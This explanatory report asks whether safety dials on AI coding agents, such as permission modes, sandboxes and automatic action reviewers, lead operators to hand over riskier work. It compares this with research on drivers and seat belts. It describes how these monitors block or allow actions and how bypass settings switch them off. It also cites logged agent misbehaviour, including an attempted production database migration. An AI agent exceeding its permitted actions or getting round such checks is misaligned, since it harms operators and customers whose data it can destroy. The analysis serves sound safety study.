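# Do user-adjustable safety dials make operators grant AI agents riskier tasks?

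## What are safety dials on AI agents, and what is risk compensation?

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run commands on a computer, edit files or send messages, and that combines many such steps to finish a task. Its operator is the person or organisation that gives it tasks and sets its limits. Agents now come with safety dials, which are settings that let the operator choose how much the agent may do without asking, or how much risk it may take.

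Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. If operators behave like that driver, they will respond to a new protection by giving the agent riskier work, which will offset some of the safety the protection adds.

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants a coding agent to migrate a database, which means changing how it arranges its records, for example by splitting one address field into four. The shop has a test database of invented customers and a live one with real orders and addresses. The commands are nearly the same for both. After a botched migration, the test database takes a few minutes to rebuild, but the same mistake on the live one may stop sales or permanently destroy records.

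*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering article from Anthropic, lists examples from the company's internal log of agент misbehaviour, including an attempt to run migrations against a production (live) database. It also describes an honest mistake in which the agent takes a shared resource for a test one. So a developer who means to hand over only the test database may still be putting the live one at some risk if the agent can reach both.

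### The settings in late 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six permission modes. Each mode determines which actions the agent may take without a permission prompt, a request for the operator to approve a single action beforehand. The table, based on Anthropic's documentation, shows how each mode applies to the developer's migration, assuming that the agent has a password for the live database and the developer has written no extra rules.

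| Mode | What the agent may do without a prompt | A migration of the live database |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read project files and run read-only commands | The developer gets a prompt |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder | The developer gets a prompt |
| Plan | Explore and write a plan, without editing the source files | It goes into the plan, which the developer approves or rejects |
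| Auto | Whatever a second AI model lets through | The second model blocks it by default |
| Don't ask | What Manual mode allows freely, plus what the operator approved in advance | Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | It runs at once |

Anthropic made Auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026, and current versions start in it on every plan when a person works in the terminal or the VS Code editor. Unattended runs still start in Manual mode, as do organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

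The second model automatically allows or blocks actions in place of the operator. It mainly checks commands and network operations, and mostly skips file reads and edits inside the project folder. Its long default block list includes production migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage, sending sensitive data outside, and switching off tests that guard security. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer.

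The developer can also change what the check blocks through messages to the agent. If the developer writes "Don't push", the check blocks uploads of code that it would otherwise allow. The developer can also permit an action that the check would otherwise block, but only by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and some blocks stay in place whatever the developer writes. "You can change the database" would presumably fail, while "run the address migration on the live orders database" might pass. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, since the check can make mistakes.

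The last row of the table is an example of a bypass mode, a setting in which the agent acts without permission prompts or any check in their place. There are a few exceptions. For example, if the agent tries to delete the developer's whole home folder, Claude Code shows a prompt and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. A recent version added a variable, with "even more dangerously" in its name, that removes this prompt too. The developer has to enable the mode when starting a session and, the first time only, accept responsibility in a warning dialog. Anthropic tells users to use this mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host machine.

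OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, arranges its controls differently. *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers that work together. The first is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's actions can reach. It can be set to read-only, write access to the current project folder, or full access, which amounts to no sandbox. The second is an approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. For a folder under version control, where earlier copies of the files are easy to restore, Codex recommends write access, with prompts before the agent goes beyond the sandbox. For any other folder, it recommends read-only. Network access is off by default, so if the shop's live database is on a remote server, the agent must ask before connecting to it.

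Users now see three modes, "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" and "Full access". "Approve for me", also known as Auto-review, sends requests to a second agent instead of the user. That agent can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, requires clear authorisation from the user for high-risk ones, and denies critical ones. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, states that changing the reviewer does not enlarge the sandbox. The ChatGPT desktop app offers the same three modes, but users must enable "Approve for me" and "Full access" in the settings before they appear in the menu.

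In a company, an administrator and a developer often share the operator's role. The administrator can set Claude Code's starting mode for everyone or disable auto mode or bypass mode, and a rule that forbids a particular action applies in every mode. Codex has similar controls. OpenAI restricts its own staff's Codex to the two smaller sandboxes, which rules out full access. The shop's developer can then adjust the dial only within the range the administrator allows.

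Dials have also spread beyond programming. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, called "dots", that each have their own computer and work across the apps the user connects. The user gives them goals, defines what they may do on their own and can add custom rules. A separate check runs before they act. Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps as well.

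### Asking, reach and appetite for risk

A safety dial can change how often the agent asks for approval, what it can access, and how much risk it accepts when choosing between two ways of doing a job. One click often changes more than one of these, so they are easy to confuse.

Codex lets an operator set the first two separately. In the read-only sandbox with prompts switched off, the agent never asks and cannot alter anything. With full access it also never asks, but it can edit any file on the computer and use the network. Counting prompts alone would not distinguish these two settings. A database can also impose its own limits. CoCo, an agent for Snowflake's databases, has an auto mode much like Claude Code's, but according to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, the database's access roles still apply to every query. No permission mode lets the agent change the live orders if its account has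 no right to do so.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) similarly distinguish autonomy from agency in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Autonomy is the extent to which an agent's makers design it to work without its user. Agency is its capacity to form and carry out intentions, which depends heavily on its tools. A program that does calculations in the background all day, using only a calculator, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many powerful tools has more agency, but less autonomy if it keeps stopping for feedback.

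Their framework has five levels of autonomy, and each takes its name from the role left to the user:

1. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and works over longer stretches.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a sign-off on something consequential.
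5. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues use "operator" only for the hands-on role at the first level, but an operator in the wider sense, the person who sets limits and assigns tasks, might play any of the five roles. In auto mode, the shop's developer is roughly an approver. In bypass mode, the developer is close to an observer but can still interrupt and give new instructions. Manual mode is harder to place because the developer approves almost every step, which keeps autonomy low by the framework's definition, yet the agent may be doing all of the planning.

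In this framework, the agent's makers choose its level of autonomy separately from its capability. Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", with which an outside body would cap the level for a given model with specific tools in a specific environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the maker would have to renew it. Safety dials give much of this choice to the operator, and their settings do not lapse when the tools or environment change. For example, when a developer switches the agent from the test database to the live one, the permission mode stays the same.

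The agent's own appetite for risk is the least familiar of the three. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, defines a risk-averse agent in the usual way, as one that prefers a high chance of a decent outcome to a lower chance of a better one. A risk-seeking agent accepts a much higher chance of failure if the possible gain is large enough. If both agents had the same permissions and the same password for the live database, the risk-averse one might copy the orders into a new table, compare the two tables and then switch over, which would take all night. The risk-seeking one might rewrite the table in place, which would take ten minutes but could fail halfway.

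Rethink Priorities describes two models of the relationship between agent and user, the agent as the user's proxy and the agent as an off-the-shelf tool, which have different implications for whose attitude to risk the agent should have. The agent's makers also have a stake, because a reckless agent can expose them to legal, reputational and moral liability. Rethink Priorities also considers three ways of fitting an agent to its user: training it to imitate the user's choices, instructing it in the prompt, and building a model of the user's preferences. It finds some methods of measuring people's attitudes to risk much more reliable than others, so a slider marked "cautious" to "bold" would need some evidence that its positions match what users want.

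None of the permission modes described above sets this attitude directly. Codex's reviewer filters the agent's proposed actions by risk but doesn't change the agent's own preferences. An operator can partly set the attitude with an instruction such as "prefer the slower method if we can undo it".

### What would count as risk compensation

Exposure is how much risky activity a person chooses and how high its stakes are. An operator's exposure is the work they hand to the agent. For example, the developer might use Manual mode and let the agent migrate the test database, but do the live migration by hand. Once the automatic check is available, the developer feels safer and hands over the live migration too. This increase in exposure is risk compensation, because it would not have happened without the check.

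Operators could feel safe because of the protection itself or because they can adjust it. If an administrator has fixed auto mode for everybody, a developer has the protection but no dial. A developer who can return to Manual mode with a keystroke has both, and may feel in control whatever the current setting. The question is whether the protection or the ability to adjust it changes which tasks operators hand over.

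Two better-known problems affect how operators supervise agents rather than which tasks they assign. Approval fatigue means approving requests without reading them because there are too many, and it can set in even when the agent works only on the test database. Automation complacency means watching an automated system less closely because it usually works.

Turning the dial towards more freedom is not in itself risk compensation either. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, reports that constant approval requests frustrate users and lead some to switch to Full Access. A developer who switches out of impatience but gives the agent the same test work has given up protection without changing their exposure, and need not have felt safer.

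Convenience is harder to separate from risk compensation. Part of Anthropic's case for auto mode is that fewer interruptions make it practical to leave an agent running for hours on a large task. A developer might therefore hand over bigger jobs because no prompts hold them up, without thinking about safety. When Claude Code presents a plan, one option both approves the plan and starts auto mode, so the operator chooses the task and the level of protection with one keystroke. If operators assigned riskier tasks after auto mode arrived, that would be equally consistent with risk compensation, convenience, or growing trust in a more capable model. Telling these apart requires varying the protection, or the operator's control over it, while keeping the agent's ability and the number of interruptions constant.

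## How can added protection lead people to take more risk, and how much can be lost?

Economists explain risk compensation by treating the risk of an activity like a price. When a protection lowers the risk, people do more of the activity. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) traces this argument to the economist Sam Peltzman, who used it in 1975 to explain why, by his estimate, US car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. In Peltzman's theory, drivers accept a higher chance of dying in exchange for speed and thrills, so they seek more of both when a safer car lowers that chance. The theory does not predict the size of this increase, which determines whether the protection is worth having.

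### A model of what an operator hands over

Suppose the online shop's developer has a queue of database jobs, all equally risky. Let x be the number of jobs the developer gives the agent each month, which is the developer's exposure. Let b(x) be the working hours this saves, and let P be the average number of hours lost per job to the agent's mistakes. If the agent botches one job in ten and each repair takes 40 hours, P is 4. The developer chooses x to make b(x) − P·x as large as possible, and the total expected harm is H = P·x. (If the jobs differed, one migration of the live database might count as dozens of test migrations.)

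The developer does best by handing over jobs until the saving from the next one, b′(x), equals its expected repair cost, P. The most useful jobs go first, so b′(x) falls as the number of jobs, x, grows. When a protection lowers P, some jobs that were not worth the risk become worth it, and x rises. Total harm is P times x, so it could rise or fall.

Whether a small fall in P raises or lowers harm depends on the elasticity of exposure, e = −(P/x)·(dx/dP), which is the percentage by which x rises when P falls by one per cent. The derivative of H with respect to P is x + P·(dx/dP), which equals x(1 − e). A small fall in P therefore reduces harm if e is below 1, leaves it unchanged if e is exactly 1, and increases it if e is above 1.

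For example, if b(x) = 10x − x²/2, the first job saves about ten hours and each further job saves about one hour less. Then b′(x) = 10 − x, and the developer chooses x = 10 − P. With P at 4, the developer hands over six jobs and expects to lose 24 hours a month. Suppose the shop then adds an automatic check that stops half the harm, so P falls to 2. With six jobs, the expected loss would drop to 12 hours. But eight jobs are now worth handing over, so it drops only to 16. The check removes eight of the 12 hours of harm it could have removed, so the offset is one third.

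The same developer and the same benefit function can produce very different offsets, depending on how dangerous the work was at the start:

| Change in P | Jobs handed over | Expected harm | Harm if exposure had not changed | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 4 | 2 to 6 | 16 to 24 | 8 | 200% |
| 4 to 2 | 6 to 8 | 24 to 16 | 12 | 33% |
| 2 to 1 | 8 to 9 | 16 to 9 | 8 | 12.5% |

In the top row, fear kept the developer from handing over nearly all tasks. Halving the risk triples the exposure, so harm rises by half. At P = 10 or more, the developer hands over nothing and the agent does no harm, so a protection that lowers P to 8 introduces harm. Aviation probably went through something similar. Few people would board an aircraft as unreliable as the Wright brothers' first machines, so such aircraft could not kill many passengers.

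In the bottom row, the developer already delegates close to ten jobs, the limit beyond which more delegation would be useless even if it were perfectly safe. The developer can therefore add little in response to a better check, and the protection keeps most of its value. This suggests looking for compensation in the work that operators withhold because they are afraid of it.

The effect also depends on which jobs the protection covers. If a check catches mistakes on the test database but misses them on the live one, live migrations are no safer, and a well-informed developer has no new reason to hand them to an agent. People also need time to learn that a protection works and to rearrange their work around it, so measuring the offset in the first few weeks may underestimate it.

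Traffic researchers can record the offset without assuming a cause. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour. In the developer's case f is −1/3, the negative of the offset. At f = −1 the measure leaves safety unchanged, and below −1 it reduces safety. Evans also allowed for f above zero, where safety improves more than engineers expected, perhaps because fastening a seat belt reminds the driver that crashes happen. The price model cannot produce this result because a lower P never leads anyone to hand over less.

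Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it builds an explanation into the name. He also doubted that drivers maximise anything. He watched people leave work, wait for a lift that was slower than the stairs and walk slowly to their cars, and found it implausible that they then traded a few seconds of driving time against a risk of death. Operators choosing tasks for an agent may be no more calculating, but they can still hand over more when the risk seems lower. The doubt applies more to the exact numbers, and Evans thought f could only be found by measurement, usually with great difficulty.

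### When the operator misjudges the protection

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the true value of P. In practice, the developer chooses based on what they believe P to be, but the harm depends on its true value.

In the earlier example, P = 4 and the developer hands over six jobs a month, so the expected harm is 24 hours. Suppose the shop then installs a check that stops 10% of the harm, but the developer thinks it stops 90%. The developer believes that P is now 0.4 and hands over 9.6 jobs a month on average. P is actually 3.6, so the expected harm rises to 3.6 × 9.6, or about 34.6 hours. If the developer had known how little the check stops, they would have handed over 6.4 jobs, and the expected harm would have been about 23 hours.

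The developer is worse off with the check too, even though it stops some mistakes. Before the check, the agent saved 42 hours a month and lost 24, for a net gain of 18. Now it saves about 50 and loses nearly 35, for a net gain of about 15.

Underestimating the protection is a much milder error. If the check stops 90% of the harm and the developer thinks it stops 10%, they hand over 6.4 jobs and expect to lose about 2.6 hours. They miss out on roughly five hours of net savings a month by being too cautious, but the work is very safe.

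Vrolix describes a related theory by the traffic psychologist Klebelsberg, who distinguished objective safety from the safety people feel. In his model, safety improves when objective safety grows faster than felt safety, and worsens when felt safety grows faster. For instance, clearing the view at a road junction might lead drivers to approach it so much faster that accidents increase. Klebelsberg's rule fits the overtrusted check well, but a protection can also increase harm when people judge the risk correctly, as in the top row of the table, where the developer knows the risk exactly.

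### Who bears the harm

If the developer knows the risk and bears all of it, compensating is in their interest. After the check lowers P from 4 to 2, staying at six jobs would give a net gain of 30 hours a month. Moving to eight gives 32, because the two extra jobs save six hours and add four hours of expected harm. Someone who counts only accidents will see a third of the benefit disappear and miss the six hours saved.

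Adams (1999) makes a strong form of this argument in *Risky Business*, a pamphlet for the free-market Adam Smith Institute. Adams, a geographer, holds that attempts to regulate risks that adults freely take on themselves will fail or have perverse effects. He treats separately the risks that one person imposes on another. In his example, a truck driver can do a cyclist great damage but the cyclist can do the driver almost none, so the driver's own balance of risk and reward leaves out most of the harm.

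The shop's developer is often in the truck driver's position. A failed migration may lose customers' orders or keep a colleague up all night restoring tables. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Vrolix defines it as arising when someone in a transaction can gain by making the other side bear their costs. Kenneth Arrow and Mark Pauly brought the idea into economics in the 1960s. In the usual example, insurance, the insurer cannot observe how carefully a policyholder drives, and the policyholder has less reason to take care because they no longer face the full cost of a crash.

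Suppose the developer bears only a quarter of the harm. With P at 4, they behave as if it were 1 and hand over nine jobs. The total harm is 36 hours, 27 of which fall on other people. If a check then halves P, the developer hands over 9.5 jobs and the total falls to 19 hours, an offset of only about 6%. The offset is small because the developer was holding back very little before the check, so a small offset is not always a sign of prudence.

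A protection that covers only the operator is worse, because it can lead the operator to take risks that increase other people's losses. Suppose that for each job handed to the agent, the developer loses three hours on average and customers lose one. The developer considers only their own loss and hands over seven jobs, so customers lose seven hours. The shop then adds automatic backups, which cut the developer's loss to one hour per job. The customers' loss per job stays the same, because restoring the shop's tables doesn't recall an email in which the agent sent one customer's address to another. The developer now hands over nine jobs, and customers lose nine hours.

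*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) applies this reasoning to systems of several AI agents that can easily undo their mistakes. The developer benefits from being able to try things and roll them back quickly, while another party pays for the computing and infrastructure and bears the wider risk of constant rollbacks. The paper recommends that every rollback should lower a lasting reputation score for the agent that caused it, and compares this with aviation safety programmes that record near misses. The remedy seems incomplete for the shop, because the score belongs to the agent but the developer chooses the jobs. It would reduce the moral hazard only if a low score also had consequences for the developer, such as limits on which jobs they could hand over.

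A 2002 article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* suggests that intervention by health and safety agencies is worthwhile where misinformation prevents people from making good trade-offs, or where the market does not make decision-makers face the risk. An overtrusted check is an example of the first, and the backups that protect only the developer are an example of the second.

### Is there a fixed level of risk?

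Peltzman's argument does not specify how large the offset is. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that it is virtually complete over time. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he concluded that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept, which he called the target level of risk.

In Wilde's theory, people continually compare the risk they feel with the risk they accept, their target, and adjust their behaviour to close the gap. When a car becomes safer, its driver speeds up or pays less attention until the felt risk returns to the target. Hoyes writes in *Risk homeostasis theory* that the target depends on the advantages and disadvantages of relatively cautious and relatively dangerous behaviour. Wilde therefore recommended changing the incentives, by rewarding drivers who avoid crashes or punishing unsafe driving, and expected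 little lasting benefit from safer cars and roads.

In the developer's model, Wilde's theory is the claim that H never changes, which requires an elasticity of exactly 1 at every level of risk. Some benefit functions have this property. For example, if b(x) = k log x, where k is a constant, the developer always chooses x = k/P, so P·x is always k. But this is a special case, and Wilde needed the property to hold generally.

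Supporters of the theory often cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries per head immediately fell sharply, and Vrolix reports that accident rates returned to their earlier levels within a year. Wilde argues that the change frightened drivers into taking more care, and that they relaxed as they got used to it. The episode is good evidence that people respond to felt danger, but weaker evidence that they have a fixed target level of risk. Driving on the right is presumably about as dangerous as driving on the left once everyone is used to it, so the old accident rate would have returned even without a fixed target.

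In Adams's version, the risk thermostat, everyone has some propensity to take risks. Adams thinks this setting varies from person to person, from high in a racing driver to low in a timid motorist, and rises with the rewards on offer. People weigh it against their sense of danger, which they form partly from their own and others' accidents. Because the setting can change, the theory is consistent with accident rates that rise or fall for decades. That makes it harder to refute than Wilde's theory but also less informative, since almost any accident rate would match some setting.

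The strongest objection to a fixed risk target is that actual risk varies so much. Evans pointed out that US deaths per mile were over 800% higher on one class of rural road than on urban interstates, and over 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988. Wilde's target concerns risk per hour, but Evans argued that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours could remove gaps this large. Drivers must know that intersections are more dangerous than the road between them, but they can't make the two equally safe, just as a pilot can't make landing as safe as cruising.

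Vrolix reports a second objection, from the traffic researcher Rune Elvik, that Wilde never explained in detail how people set their target or how to measure it. If researchers can infer the target only from the accident rate, the theory is nearly circular, because it uses that target to explain the same accident rate. Wilde also framed the theory for whole populations, so it is difficult to apply to one driver or to one developer choosing a task.

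A defender of risk homeostasis could instead claim that people keep the risk they feel constant, whatever the real risk is. Evans allowed that this was possible. A belted driver on a modern freeway might feel as safe as a driver on a country road in 1920. But this is a different theory, and it does not imply that safety measures fail. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) makes a similar distinction between risk compensation, an observable pattern of behaviour, and risk homeostasis, a proposed psychological mechanism that might explain it. Finding that people compensate does not show that they have a fixed target level of risk, or that they compensate fully.

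### How compensation could work through a dial

The developer in the model decides only how much work to hand over. An operator with a safety dial also chooses the setting, and can offset added protection by handing over more work or by choosing a less protective setting.

A cautious setting may encourage higher-stakes tasks. Suppose the developer moves Claude Code from Auto mode to Manual mode, feels safer because the agent must now ask before running most commands, and hands over the live migration for the first time. This is the response in the basic model, where P falls and x rises. The danger depends on how well the developer reads the prompts. If approval fatigue sets in, the prompts stop little, and the developer is in the same position as the one who believed they had 90% protection but had 10%.

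A trusted check may also encourage a looser setting, even if the tasks stay the same. Suppose the check lowers P from 4 to 2. After a month without trouble, the developer turns off the remaining permission prompts, which raises P to 3. Six jobs now bring 18 hours of expected harm instead of 12, so half the benefit is lost. At P = 3 a seventh job is also worth handing over. If the developer adds it, the expected harm reaches 21 hours and the offset rises to three quarters. A researcher who looked only at which tasks were handed over would see one extra job and miss most of the loss.

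In both cases the operator takes more risk because they feel protected. The third route to a dangerous combination is forgetting a setting. The developer turns on bypass mode to rebuild the test database in a sandbox, which is reasonable. Two hours later, with bypass mode still on, they connect to the live database in the same session and ask for a quick fix. The stakes have risen while the protection stayed low, but this is not risk compensation because nothing made the developer feel safer.

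A log might not distinguish the forgetful developer from one who trusts the agent, since it would show a live migration in bypass mode for both. Asking them which mode was on would help, because the forgetful one would be surprised to learn it was bypass mode. A reminder of the current setting would probably stop that developer, but would do little to deter one who had chosen bypass mode deliberately.

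### When compensation is likely

In a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000, James Hedlund proposed four conditions for judging when people will compensate for added protection by taking more risk. Vrolix lists them as visibility, effect, motivation and control. According to Vrolix, people will not compensate if any one of them is missing.

Visibility means that people notice the measure. Evans found no measurable response to any safety change that road users could not see. This implies that operators of AI agents will respond to a new mode or a prominent announcement, but will hardly respond if the company quietly improves the model behind an automatic check. The quiet improvement should therefore keep nearly all its benefit. Prominently announcing a check that has barely improved would be the worst combination, because it raises exposure and leaves P almost unchanged.

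The measure must also affect the user, either by changing how the activity feels or by changing how dangerous it seems. Auto mode does this in every session by removing most of the prompts. A nightly backup runs in the background, and some developers may not think about it until they need it. Hedlund's condition therefore predicts a stronger response to auto mode than to the backup, but a developer who feels no safer without prompts may respond only to the convenience.

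Motivation requires that the operator gain something from riskier behaviour. A developer with a backlog of live migrations and a deadline has plenty to gain from handing them to the agent. A student who uses the agent on practice projects has no live database to give it, so a better check should change the student's behaviour little. The offset could therefore differ a good deal between operators with identical software. It should also grow as agents become able to do more of the valuable, dangerous jobs, because operators will gain more by handing them over.

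Control is the user's freedom to change what they do. Drivers have a lot of it, because the police enforce most traffic laws only loosely. Developers who run coding agents on their own computers also have a lot. But in a company, the administrator may have disabled bypass mode, and the agent's account may lack permission to change the live orders. The developer then can't hand over the live migration, however safe they feel. Hedlund's condition predicts little compensation in that case, at least until the developer persuades someone to widen the agent's access.

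Elvik's own list, also in Vrolix's review, adds two predictions. One is that people are more likely to relax if they were already taking special care against the risk being reduced. Drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will speed up when it is widened. Similarly, an operator who has deliberately kept the agent away from payments should relax more when a check on payments is added than one who never worried about them.

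The other is that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less severe. Drivers feel the effect of better brakes immediately but get no feedback from an airbag until a crash. If this carried over to agents, people would compensate more for an automatic check that blocks bad commands than for a backup that repairs the damage. But a backup may be unlike an airbag, because a developer can use an undo command twenty times a day and see it work each time. With that much feedback, undo could feel more like better brakes, which would fit the worry in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that easy recovery makes people careless.

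## What did drivers do when cars became safer or began to steer themselves?

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a windshield that is hard to penetrate, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Sam Peltzman wanted to know whether these rules reduced road deaths.

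To estimate what would have happened without the safety rules, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to US road deaths from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, speed, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers. He then used the model to predict the death rate after 1965. The actual rate was about the same as the predicted one. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his most confident conclusion, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Deaths inside cars were lower than predicted, but deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars were higher. This is what we would expect if better-protected drivers took more risks at other people's expense.

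Peltzman was more cautious in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a longer monograph from the same year, where he described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

Peltzman's result depends heavily on the death rate he predicted for a world without the rules. If deaths would have risen faster than that, the rules saved lives that his method could not detect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, found errors in the analysis and argued that the model failed to predict death rates even before the rules. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data. He concluded that the safety laws had been important in reducing deaths, and found little or no sign of an offset.

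Peltzman's study therefore gives weak support for a complete offset. But he was right to look at people outside the car. A seat belt cannot protect a pedestrian, so if belts change the number of pedestrians who die, they must do so by changing how people drive.

### Seat belt laws

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used this idea with much better data. They collected belt use and road deaths for the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. New York's belt law took effect in December 1984, and almost all other states had one by 1997. Because states adopted laws at different times, they could compare states that had just adopted a law with states that had not, while accounting for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes.

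People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts save lives. This had misled earlier researchers, so Cohen and Einav isolated the changes in belt use that came from seat belt laws. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 for laws that let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else.

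The table gives their estimates of how deaths per mile change when belt use rises by 10% (for instance, from 50% to 55% of people).

| Comparison | Deaths in cars | Deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|
| All states and years together | 1.1% more | 1.6% more |
| Changes within each state | 0.5% fewer | 1.2% fewer |
| Only changes that came from belt laws | 1.3% fewer | 0.4% fewer, but too uncertain to distinguish from no change |

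The apparent harm in the top row disappears in the better comparisons. On its own, that row looks like strong evidence of compensation, and some earlier researchers had read similar results that way. Cohen and Einav also checked the number of reported accidents in 17 states over six years and again found no significant effect of belt use.

The estimates still do not rule out a modest offset. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, extra deaths outside cars would cancel about a fifth of the lives saved inside them. In Cohen and Einav's alternative model, which assumes that each percentage point of belt use has the same effect, the upper end is about two fifths. Both figures are far below the complete offset that Peltzman reported.

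Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. Compensation could explain part of this gap, since belted drivers who drive less carefully endanger themselves and their passengers too. But people who buckle up only because of a law may also differ from those who already wore belts, and the official estimate may have been too high.

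The main result has held up with more data. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a 2023 study by Anderson and colleagues as a successful replication. The study found that the stricter kind of seat belt law was associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars.

Deaths are an indirect measure of how people drive. When Newfoundland began enforcing a seat belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%. Researchers recorded drivers' speed, following distance, stopping at amber lights and left turns in front of oncoming traffic, both there and in Nova Scotia, which had no belt law. The changes were similar in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways. The researchers found no sign in these behaviours that belts made drivers bolder.

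### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes seem more likely to change how people drive. When the driver brakes hard, they release and reapply the brakes many times a second, which keeps the wheels from locking so the driver can still steer. On test tracks, they shorten stopping distances on many surfaces, especially wet ones. A driver who has tried them knows what they can do, and can use the shorter stopping distance to go faster or follow more closely.

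In the best-known test, described in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as the others, or slightly more often. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes helped in some conditions.

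Random assignment is a major strength, because cautious drivers could not choose the safer cars. However, the researchers recorded the behaviour years after most of the crashes, so they could not directly link the two. A single taxi fleet also has too few crashes to rule out a modest benefit. Taxi drivers earn more by finishing trips sooner, so they have a stronger reason than most people to use better brakes to drive faster.

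*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) observed taxis on the way to Oslo airport and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely, while airbags made no clear difference. This fits Elvik's prediction that people compensate more for protection that prevents accidents. But the drivers were not randomly assigned to their cars, so those who liked to follow closely may have preferred cars with better brakes.

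Ordinary drivers responded less. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ran a research programme on the question, partly because drivers on test tracks had appeared to compensate. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes one such experiment with 80 people. Forty drove with anti-lock brakes after hearing about their benefits, and half of those also practised emergency stops. Only the drivers who had practised went significantly faster than those with standard brakes. Apparently, drivers had to feel the anti-lock brakes work before they would drive faster with them.

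Mazzae and colleagues tested whether this happened on real roads by putting laser speed guns and cameras on bridges over four Ohio highways. They recorded almost 10,000 licence plates and used vehicle records to find out which cars had anti-lock brakes. At every site, cars with anti-lock brakes went slightly faster on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. Newer cars also went faster, which could account for some of the gap. The observations came from fairly straight highways in daylight, where few drivers are thinking about their brakes, so they are weak evidence of how people drive on a wet bend.

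In a second experiment, NHTSA researchers lent each driver one of six cars fitted with recording instruments for two months. The anti-lock brakes worked for only one of those months. The researchers found that the brakes had no significant effect on any of their measures of driving. With so few cars, they could have missed a small change, but probably not a large one.

One reason may be that many people knew very little about anti-lock brakes. In a telephone survey that Mazzae and colleagues discuss, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had them, and 65% of drivers with anti-lock brakes had received no instruction before using them. In a separate experiment, researchers suddenly pushed a Styrofoam car into drivers' path. On dry roads, 69% of the drivers did not brake hard enough to activate the anti-lock system or lock the wheels. Such drivers would rarely feel the extra protection,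 so they had little chance to learn to rely on it.

### A safety gain that nearly disappeared

The crash statistics for anti-lock brakes look at first like a clear example of risk compensation. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) analysed US crashes from 1995 to 2007. Cars with anti-lock brakes had 13% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals, but 9% more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road. The net effect on all fatal crashes was close to zero.

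But drivers did not necessarily offset the benefit by driving more dangerously. In the early 1990s, when the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was about 28%, many drivers did not know how to use antilock brakes. Some lifted their foot when the pedal vibrated, although the system works only under firm pressure. Safety organisations then ran campaigns to teach drivers to keep braking, and the increase shrank to 9%. The increase was about the same in newer and older cars, so the design of the brakes was probably not to blame.

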